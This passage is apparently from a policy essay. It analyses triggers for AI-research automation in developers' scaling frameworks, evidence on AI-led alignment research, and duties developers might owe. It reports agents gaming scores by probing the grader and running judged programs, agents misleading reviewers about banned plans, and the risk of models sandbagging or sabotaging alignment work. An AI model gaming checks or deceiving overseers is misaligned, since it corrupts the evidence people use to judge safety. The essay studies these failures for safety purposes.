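For a commitment about alignment, though, the share of work done by AI matters even if progress doesn't speed up. When Claude leads a task, a person supervises but no longer does most of the work. As Claude leads more tasks, the company depends more on the model's honesty and on its own ability to check the results. A trigger based on AI's share of the work would track this dependence more directly than one based on speed.

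### The substitution test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a substitution test but no trigger based on the share of work done by AI. Anthropic's models meet the test in version 3.4 if they can "fully substitute" for the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those people cost.

The allowance for cost means the threshold would be reached earlier. A model might be able to replace the staff at five times the price some time before it could do so at the same price, and Anthropic would cross the threshold at the earlier date. Karnofsky's original version of the test required a similar total cost.

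However, the words "fully" and "entire" delay the trigger. If AI did 90% of the research work almost instantly and people still had to do the remaining 10%, the company could work up to ten times as fast without meeting the test, as long as nothing else slowed it down. Shortages of computing power would make the real gain smaller, but the test would still not detect it.

A company is unlikely to stop its researchers from working just to test whether AI can replace them, so it has to infer the answer from other evidence. Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report of February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and development in key fields. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its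 tools. That is a lower bar than full automation, so a model that can't meet it can't replace the whole research staff either.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in this evidence. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 45%. Five people at first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

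The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the tier of safeguards at stake, and the key question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. A trigger has to work before that kind of evidence from public use is available.

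METR also objected to the argument's logic, because Opus 4.6 might dramatically speed up AI research even if it could not fully automate it. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

### The acceleration test

Anthropic's acceleration test is meant to detect that case. The company meets the test if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the speed-up looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

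Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power for a model grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company moving twice as fast would make that gain in one year. An 18-fold gain is twice as large as a 9-fold gain, but it is only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

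In the same example, if computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input to research does not always produce twice the progress, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

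OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher bar. A model reaches its Critical level of self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" (a leading indicator) or if it meets a lagging indicator based on the speed of progress. To meet the lagging indicator, the model must produce an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and that pace must last for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that pace, it would go through about four generations of models in the meantime.

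To apply either version, a company needs a measure of capability that works across many generations of models. Anthropic uses its own form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The method, which hugobowne describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can place a model on the scale even if the model has taken only some of them. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams.

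Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*. An index's method can also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a move to a new statistical model for the public index on 4 November 2026. A commitment that refers to an index should specify which version counts and what happens to the baseline when the method changes.

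The baseline is open to dispute. Anthropic compares current progress both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. This prevents the company from choosing an unusually slow period as the baseline, but it must still decide when AI's contributions became significant. If the baseline includes months when AI was already speeding up the work, the doubling will be harder to reach.

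### Why steady progress doesn't count

Anthropic has revised its AI research triggers repeatedly. The first version of its policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could replicate themselves and adapt, but none for AI research. Version 2.0 added one in October 2024. It also replaced predefined tests with a required argument that models were far enough from the thresholds, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often to specify beforehand. Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold into two in March 2025. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

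The July revision, version 3.4, settled that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only kept progress from slowing. Suppose the contribution from everything else falls by half, perhaps because the easier ideas have run out, while AI doubles what the researchers achieve. The overall rate of progress stays the same, although it is twice what it would have been without AI.

Its reason is that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic, self-reinforcing improvement. If the gains from AI have so far only offset a slowdown elsewhere, there is good reason to expect that trend to continue. The rule also makes the trigger easier to check, because a company can observe whether its models are improving faster but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI.

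The exclusion makes sense for the danger of a sudden acceleration but less so for other dangers of automated research. IFP points out that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the current rate. AI could then do most of the research, and people could lose track of how it was done, without any acceleration. Anthropic's substitution test would apply only once AI could replace everyone. Anthropic's separate provision on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings would apply earlier, but it mainly requires the company to report on the risk.

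When progress speeds up, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from AI. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, when AI tools could do far less research than they can now. A new training method, more staff or more computing power can produce the same speedup. OpenAI found that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in 2026 and that the increase was associated with greater use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

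A controlled experiment would help, but no leading company will make half its researchers work without AI for a year. Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated the company's overall acceleration at about twofold. It regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

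Anthropic's wording requires only that automation is "plausibly" a substantial cause of the doubling, so the company doesn't have to determine automation's exact share. This is sensible for a precautionary trigger, because requiring proof could delay the duty until long after the event.

### The four measures in September 2026

If a company had written one trigger of each kind, it would have received four different answers in September 2026.

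| Measure | Latest evidence | State of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Task tests | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon somewhere between 11.3 and more than 270 hours | Met at most plausible levels, but no longer informative |
| Share of work | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Rising steeply |
| Substitution test | No measured area of Anthropic's work fully autonomous | Not met |
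| Acceleration test | Anthropic's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times | No sustained doubling found |

On the share-of-work test, Claude's share of AI-led work had grown at least 26-fold in six months, while on the acceleration test, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. The speed-up estimate is from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The two results are compatible if AI was mostly taking over work that had not been holding research back, or if its effect had yet to appear in finished models.

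Evidence about the speed of progress was mixed. In spring 2026, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. In August, IFP reported that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

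METR's figure for the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times reported earlier in the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models. METR's data included three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, and Globaia attributes the higher figure mainly to these newer models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. An outside organisation limited to released models might therefore have concluded that the company had not met the trigger.

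METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The pace had roughly doubled even though AI had not met the substitution test, which METR's earlier review had said was possible.

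The estimate has weaknesses that matter for a trigger set at exactly two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and if so, a fairer baseline would give a smaller multiple. Outsiders could not check how much these problems mattered because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff did not fully agree with one another.

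Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, based partly on models it had not yet built, which the policy allowed because it included the word "expect". Without that word, Anthropic could have waited to see from more models whether 1.9 was really 2.

### Early triggers and late ones

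Alignment research may take years and may fail, so a commitment to do it needs a trigger that comes well before full automation. The substitution test comes too late. The acceleration test is somewhat better, but its evidence builds up only as a company finishes new models. METR published its result about a year after the faster growth it found had begun. At double speed, that year contained two years' worth of progress. A forecast can give earlier warning, but the company making it may have reasons to prefer a low one.

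A trigger based on AI's share of the work would probably have been met sooner. If Anthropic had promised to act when Claude led 10% of its AI research, it would have reached that level between February and August, roughly three to nine months before it declared the acceleration threshold met. A trigger set at a two-hour time horizon with a 50% success rate would have been met even earlier, because Opus 4.5 passed that level before METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, at least ten months before the declaration.

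These dates are easy to choose in hindsight. Nobody knew in January how soon a model with a five-hour horizon would lead to a doubling of progress, and Todd's doubts in the spring were reasonable given the evidence he had. An early trigger will sometimes impose a duty when no acceleration follows. That is tolerable if the duty takes little effort and is useful anyway, such as better measurement or preparation for more alignment work. An early trigger that stopped a company from training new models would be much harder to defend.

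A commitment could therefore use task tests or work share to trigger preparations, and reserve its most demanding duties for substitution or acceleration. Any one of the early measures should be enough, because each can miss something. If all were required, a saturated test or a generous definition of human involvement could delay preparations. Stronger evidence makes sense for the most demanding duties, but Anthropic was right to let either substitution or acceleration suffice, because its experience in November shows that acceleration can come first.

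Comparing several measures can also help explain changes. If work share rises while capabilities improve at the usual rate, the company can look for a bottleneck or for AI-led work of little value. If capabilities speed up while work share barely moves, computing power or a new training method becomes a more likely cause. In its earlier review, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, including the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on different research inputs. These could show a change before a new model was ready and would make attribution less dependent on employee polls.

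IFP sees a political advantage in concrete thresholds. Some people oppose slowing automated research because they doubt that it can produce a dramatic speed-up, and they might accept a rule that applies only if one occurs. But IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress remained exponential. A late threshold is easier to agree on partly because opponents of a slowdown don't expect AI to reach it, but it would leave policymakers less time to respond if AI did.

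OpenAI's framework has a wide gap between its early and late triggers. Security controls are the only measures that its High level clearly requires. The acceleration test for its Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months. If OpenAI doubled its 2024 pace, as Anthropic appears to have doubled its own earlier pace, it would still be far below that threshold. It would not have to halt development or do more alignment research unless it decided that it had a superhuman research scientist.

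## How can anyone tell whether AI does alignment research well?

A company could meet any of the triggers for automated AI research while its models were still poor at alignment research, because none of those triggers measures whether AI can produce sound evidence that the next model is safe. Models can also become good at some alignment research before a company meets its trigger. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents were outscoring people on one well-defined alignment problem, seven months before the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

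There are good reasons to expect AI to take over capabilities research first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it could, but they can't safely give it the opportunity. So they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for AI to learn from and few experts to give feedback.

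He expects that any AI that can escape human control will also be capable of expert-level alignment research. But developers might be unable to get that research from it safely or to recognise good work. A trigger for alignment research therefore has to test work that a developer can obtain and check. It also has to specify the kind of alignment research it covers, because AI may be good at one kind and poor at another.

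### What a score can judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, success means improving a clear measure, such as the rate at which a model lies in a test. Empirical research takes more judgement, because people must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can prove them wrong. Science has a fairly good record of evaluating such work. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as an account of how AI could become dangerous or a strategy for preventing it, only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers work in much the same way, and they disagree far more than physicists do.

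One project can involve all of these. Suppose training reduces how often a model lies in test conversations from 30% to 5%. Researchers can easily measure that drop, but they need more experiments to find out whether the model became more honest or merely learned to recognise the test. Someone must also judge whether all the evidence justifies letting the model run the company's servers. That is partly a conceptual question, because nobody can safely test the answer before relying on it.

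### A weak teacher and a strong student

The agents that outscored people in April were working on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem where results can be scored numerically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents a weak model that labels training examples, often incorrectly, and a stronger model that learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

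Their measure is the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 points, or three-quarters of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers reached their 23% by tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 97%, working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings and code.

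The comparison favours the agents in several ways. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had the researchers' code, and Anthropic plots the agents' progress starting from the human result. The agents still solved most of the problem as posed, and did so cheaply, but the experiment can't show how people would have done with the same freedom and time.

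The result is weak evidence that AI is acquiring research taste, although IFP cites it to support that claim. People chose the problem and the measure, and the agents did much better when each was given a different broad direction to start from. Without those directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Wen and colleagues wonder whether this kind of research needs taste at all, or only enough variety, since an agent that can easily try many ideas has less need to choose well among them.

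The best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, but another worked on maths and failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of drawing out the larger model's judgements was too crude, so the method may not be at fault.

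The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On the coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They could also work out the correct label by changing a single answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and patching the environment did not stop the agents from finding new ones. Some tricks even worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to check whether methods generalised. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

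### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, was broader and had stronger defences against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

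Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or using benchmark data.

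For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30% instead of 50%. A method gets zero overall if it fails to improve the model's score on one or more benchmarks.

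The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model. The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one benchmark.

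The researchers also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to achieve this.

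Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents' final results closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the proposals of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of the difference between the averages comes from the weaker human proposals.

The people also had no chance to see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, which may have won partly by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent costs $4 an hour and a person $150, so a developer might choose agents even if people did better work per hour.

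Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. But all the agents had already read the same human literature and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. They were good at refining known methods for known problems, which is useful but different from discovering a problem nobody has described.

The agents' methods may also have harmed the models. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general capabilities because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the report,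 says only that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities, and its title limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

### Sixty hours on an early production model

The agents in these tests were much more capable than the small models they trained. A developer that relies on automated alignment research will eventually need a model to help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 help align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its production models.

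Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. It could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

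Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the work that a developer would want to automate. However, the 65% is a score on the Petri audit, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures they had set out to fix, and they caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that a model may go through afterwards.

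### Two papers and their original authors

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that reduced the ten failures, did badly when nobody gave it a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

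The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including debugging their computing systems and running hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they struggled when an idea didn't work at first. They dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers weren't good enough, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

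One of the errors would be dangerous in safety work. When a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data failed, the agent concluded that no method of that kind could work. The human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An agent would make a similar mistake if it tried a few ways of detecting deception, found nothing and reported that the model was honest.

The study is small, and only one of its two questions is close to alignment. That question is how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other is ordinary machine learning. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. No human team worked under the same six-day limit. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one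 experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

Even so, the contrast with the August experiment is informative because the underlying model was the same. Opus 4.8 could search for a better training method when it got a benchmark score after each attempt. It did much worse when it had to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to start again. Wen and Chen's experiments cover alignment work that can be scored numerically. The persona paper is a single case of empirical research, and none of the experiments tested conceptual work.

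### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader could check its equations or trust it because professors wrote it. Researchers usually do both with a colleague's paper. They read the argument, and they have some reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, so they need to check its output more thoroughly.

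Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think AI's mistakes will also be harder to find. If AI is trained to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that people miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that lets the model under test tell it is being tested. These problems can arise even if the AI doing the research has no hidden plan.

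A benchmark reduces this difficulty by replacing a person's opinion with a score, but someone still has to decide what the score means and how to combine it with other evidence. Suppose each of three safety audits has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the audits are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If the same model designed all three and has one blind spot, the chance could still be one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as similar models produce more of the research, and the overall safety assessment could be badly wrong even if every individual result is correct.

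The August experiment also relied on process checks. The agents' short papers were fixed in advance, so the agents could not change their explanations to suit the results, and monitors compared the papers with the code. But the monitors ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

Carlsmith hopes AI can take on empirical alignment research first, and that developers can use large amounts of this research to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, agents could run many experiments on how to predict a model's behaviour on tasks that people can't grade. He is cautiously optimistic that developers won't need major conceptual advances before they have AI that can safely do expert-level alignment research. But he accepts that a safety case for such a system would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many separate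 findings into one judgement of risk. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so anyone who sets a trigger that requires expert-level work has to specify which experts will judge it.

### A model that does the work badly on purpose

A misaligned model might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best work ("sandbagging"), because good alignment research might expose it or lead to successors that don't share its goals. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming in this way, but he considers it a serious risk for later ones.

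A high score on a well-protected test is good evidence that a model can do the tested task, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. It doesn't show that the model will try as hard, or as honestly, when nobody can check the work. A low score could mean that the model is unable to do the research or that it is unwilling. If a developer's duties began only when its models scored well at alignment research, a model could delay them by deliberately underperforming. Low scores on alignment research should therefore never postpone duties triggered by the automation of AI research in general.

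In the August experiment, the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

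### Which results could count

The August experiment could be the basis for an early trigger covering alignment work whose results can be scored numerically. The trigger might be that agents outperform experienced researchers on several known failures, when both can make repeated attempts and an outside body holds the final benchmarks. Anthropic has not run that comparison, but under the looser one it did run, the trigger would have been met in August 2026, about three months before the company declared its general threshold met. A developer that waited for the general threshold would have been late to use AI for this part of alignment research.

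For empirical research, the method of Kirgis and colleagues is a better basis for a trigger. A developer could commission agents to work on, say, ten unpublished alignment questions and set in advance how many of the resulting papers the original authors must find acceptable. The graders could compare these papers with those of a human team given the same six days. Opus 4.8 failed on both of its questions, so it would probably not have met such a trigger, though later models might. AI reviewers could not yet replace the human graders. They rejected both of the agents' papers, but both were bad, so it is unknown whether they would have recognised a good one.

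Conceptual research has no comparable test. A panel of named experts could vote on whether an AI system's arguments are as good as those of leading researchers, but the vote would reflect all the field's disagreements.

Proving that a developer has met an obligation requires different evidence, which must be about the model it trained, regardless of who did the research. If the developer promised to reduce deception or sycophancy by a stated amount, benchmarks that neither its staff nor its agents had seen could settle whether it had done so. The benchmarks would need enough questions to detect a moderate loss of capability. The 60-hour result would not qualify on its own, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same audit score that was reported. A separate audit by outsiders could provide an independent check. If the developer had promised to show that its model was safe to trust with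 further research, even a perfect score on all ten failures would be only part of the evidence needed.

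## What should a developer owe once the trigger is met?

An obligation to do alignment research is useful only if developers would otherwise do too little of it. Their use of human researchers suggests that they would. AI companies already employ many people who could work on alignment, but most of them work on making models more capable. A company that assigned most of its automated researchers to alignment would be reversing its current priorities.

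A company might answer that its current models aren't dangerous enough to justify such a change, and that it will put safety first once AI can do research by itself. But by then the leading company may be only a few months ahead of its nearest rival, and it could lose that lead if it diverts most of its AI labour to alignment. It could give the same reason for waiting at every later stage.

On a more hopeful view, a constant share could be enough. A company that keeps 5% of its research labour on alignment will do far more alignment research once AI multiplies the total. The extra labour might even help alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities research needs large experiments, so a shortage of computing power may hold it back, while much alignment research needs less computing. But some alignment research, such as mapping everything a large model represents internally, could take more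 computing than training the model did.

Even if a constant share would be enough, a company may not keep its share constant. It might pay for alignment only when misbehaving models get in the way of its products. It would then work hard to stop a coding agent from deleting customers' files, but might do little to find out how the same agent behaves when nobody can check. An obligation has to secure this less visible work, because customers are already asking for agents that don't delete their files.

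### A fixed share of research labour

The simplest obligation is to devote a minimum share of research labour to alignment. Suppose a developer has research labour equivalent to 100 people, counting AI systems by the work they do, and devotes 5% of it to alignment. Automation then multiplies the total by ten.

| | Before | After, with a 5% share | After, with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 5 | 50 | 200 |
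| All other research | 95 | 950 | 800 |
| Ratio | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 4 |

With a 5% share, the developer does ten times as much alignment research as before, but its other research has also grown tenfold, so the ratio between them is unchanged. A 20% share provides four times as much alignment labour as a 5% share and leaves about 16% less for other research. If total labour were doubling every four months, other research would make up that loss in about a month.

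Whether the absolute amount or the ratio matters depends on the work. Some tasks have a fixed size. Suppose it takes 600 researcher-months to build a system that records and searches everything a company's agents do. Five researchers would need ten years, 50 would need one year and 200 would need three months. For a task like this, the absolute amount matters, so a constant 5% of a much larger total is a big improvement.

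Other tasks must be repeated for each new model. Suppose a new generation of models needs 200 researcher-months of alignment research to make it safe and 1,900 researcher-months of other research. Before automation, the 95 other researchers finish in 20 months, while the five alignment researchers do 100 researcher-months of work, half of what the new models need. If automation multiplies both groups by ten, leaving alignment with the same 5% share, the other research takes only two months. The 50 alignment researchers again do 100 researcher-months in that time, so the developer still does half the necessary safety work.

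In this example, with a 20% share, the other research takes a little under two and a half months, and alignment gets 475 researcher-months, more than twice what it needs. About 10% would have been just enough. But nobody knows the real requirement, and it may rise with each generation if more capable models are harder to check.

Extra labour also can't speed up some of the work, and only a delay provides time for it. For example, testing whether a model's behaviour stays stable over three months takes three months. People also need time to read and question what automated researchers produce, especially if, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, the remaining mistakes are ones that people tend to miss.

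A commitment must also specify what the developer is promising a share of. It should cover both agents' working hours and computing power for experiments, because agents without computing power won't achieve much, however many hours they work. The share should also be of current totals, unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge of 2023, which the company reportedly did not keep.

The main weakness of a fixed share is that the developer decides what counts as alignment research. Work on resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A developer could get from 5% to 20% by relabelling projects it was going to do anyway. It could make this harder by publishing the list of projects behind the original 5% and applying the same definition afterwards. Even then, it could fill the quota with cheap work. AI agents cost far less than people and do best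 at problems with a score, so thousands of hours spent raising benchmark scores might satisfy the promise while harder questions went unanswered.

There is no agreed figure for the share of resources a developer should devote to safety work. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, to write guidelines for managing very rapid progress. IFP lists the division of resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment as one subject for the guidelines, but doesn't suggest a percentage. It does say CAISI could sign contracts with AI companies to support safety research, for example by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams. A company would find it easier to promise a large share if the government paid for part of it.

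### Moving resources out of risky research

IFP's own pacing proposal goes beyond reserving a share of resources for alignment. If automated research passed a set risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move talent and computing power out of the most dangerous research. They could use these resources to make automated research safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences against them. The resources could also go towards spreading the benefits of existing AI, by serving more users and developing applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

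This would make pacing less costly. A company that stops its riskiest research could still earn money from the computing power it frees, and the public would get more use out of existing AI. IFP thinks capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. It also fears a government with no plan would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

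However, a developer could meet such a duty without doing any more alignment research. In the example above, it might move 150 of its 950 other researchers into new products. The most dangerous research would shrink by about 16%, as it would under the 20% share, but alignment would still have only 50 researchers. The new products might then pay for a larger training run. If the duty is meant to increase alignment research, it needs to set a minimum amount of the moved resources that must go to alignment.

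IFP sees most of the value in having companies and the government plan together for the day after an explosion in capabilities, and it is not yet asking them to commit to particular guidelines. The guidelines would include if-then commitments, required levels of human oversight, preferred alignment techniques, and instructions for reassigning researchers and computing power. This planning does not bind anyone, but it could produce the definitions and figures that a later binding commitment would need.

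### Named work for each stage

A share sets how much work a developer does, but not what the work is for. The alternative is to list the safety work a developer must finish before its models reach each new stage. In 2024, when Anthropic's policy still tied safeguards to numbered capability levels, it was natural to plan safety research the same way.

Before AI could do most research, the developer would learn how to train trustworthy research assistants. It would also build safeguards that work even against a model trying to cause harm, and draft safety cases for models it had not yet trained. It would always have tests ready one stage ahead, since a good test takes several attempts to get right. Once AI could do most research, the developer would use it to find out how to align systems far more capable than people, and finish this work before building them.

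Drafting a safety case early is useful because it exposes missing evidence, and the developer's research can then concentrate on the gaps.

Because research agendas go out of date quickly, it is safer to list questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, and leave the methods open. The last item on the list is a discovery, which nobody can schedule. A more modest final goal would be AI systems that people can trust about as much as respected human experts. This goal seems more achievable as research, but the developer would then need to wait, perhaps for several years, before building anything much more capable, and competition makes a long wait hard to promise.

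### Minimum safeguards for automated research

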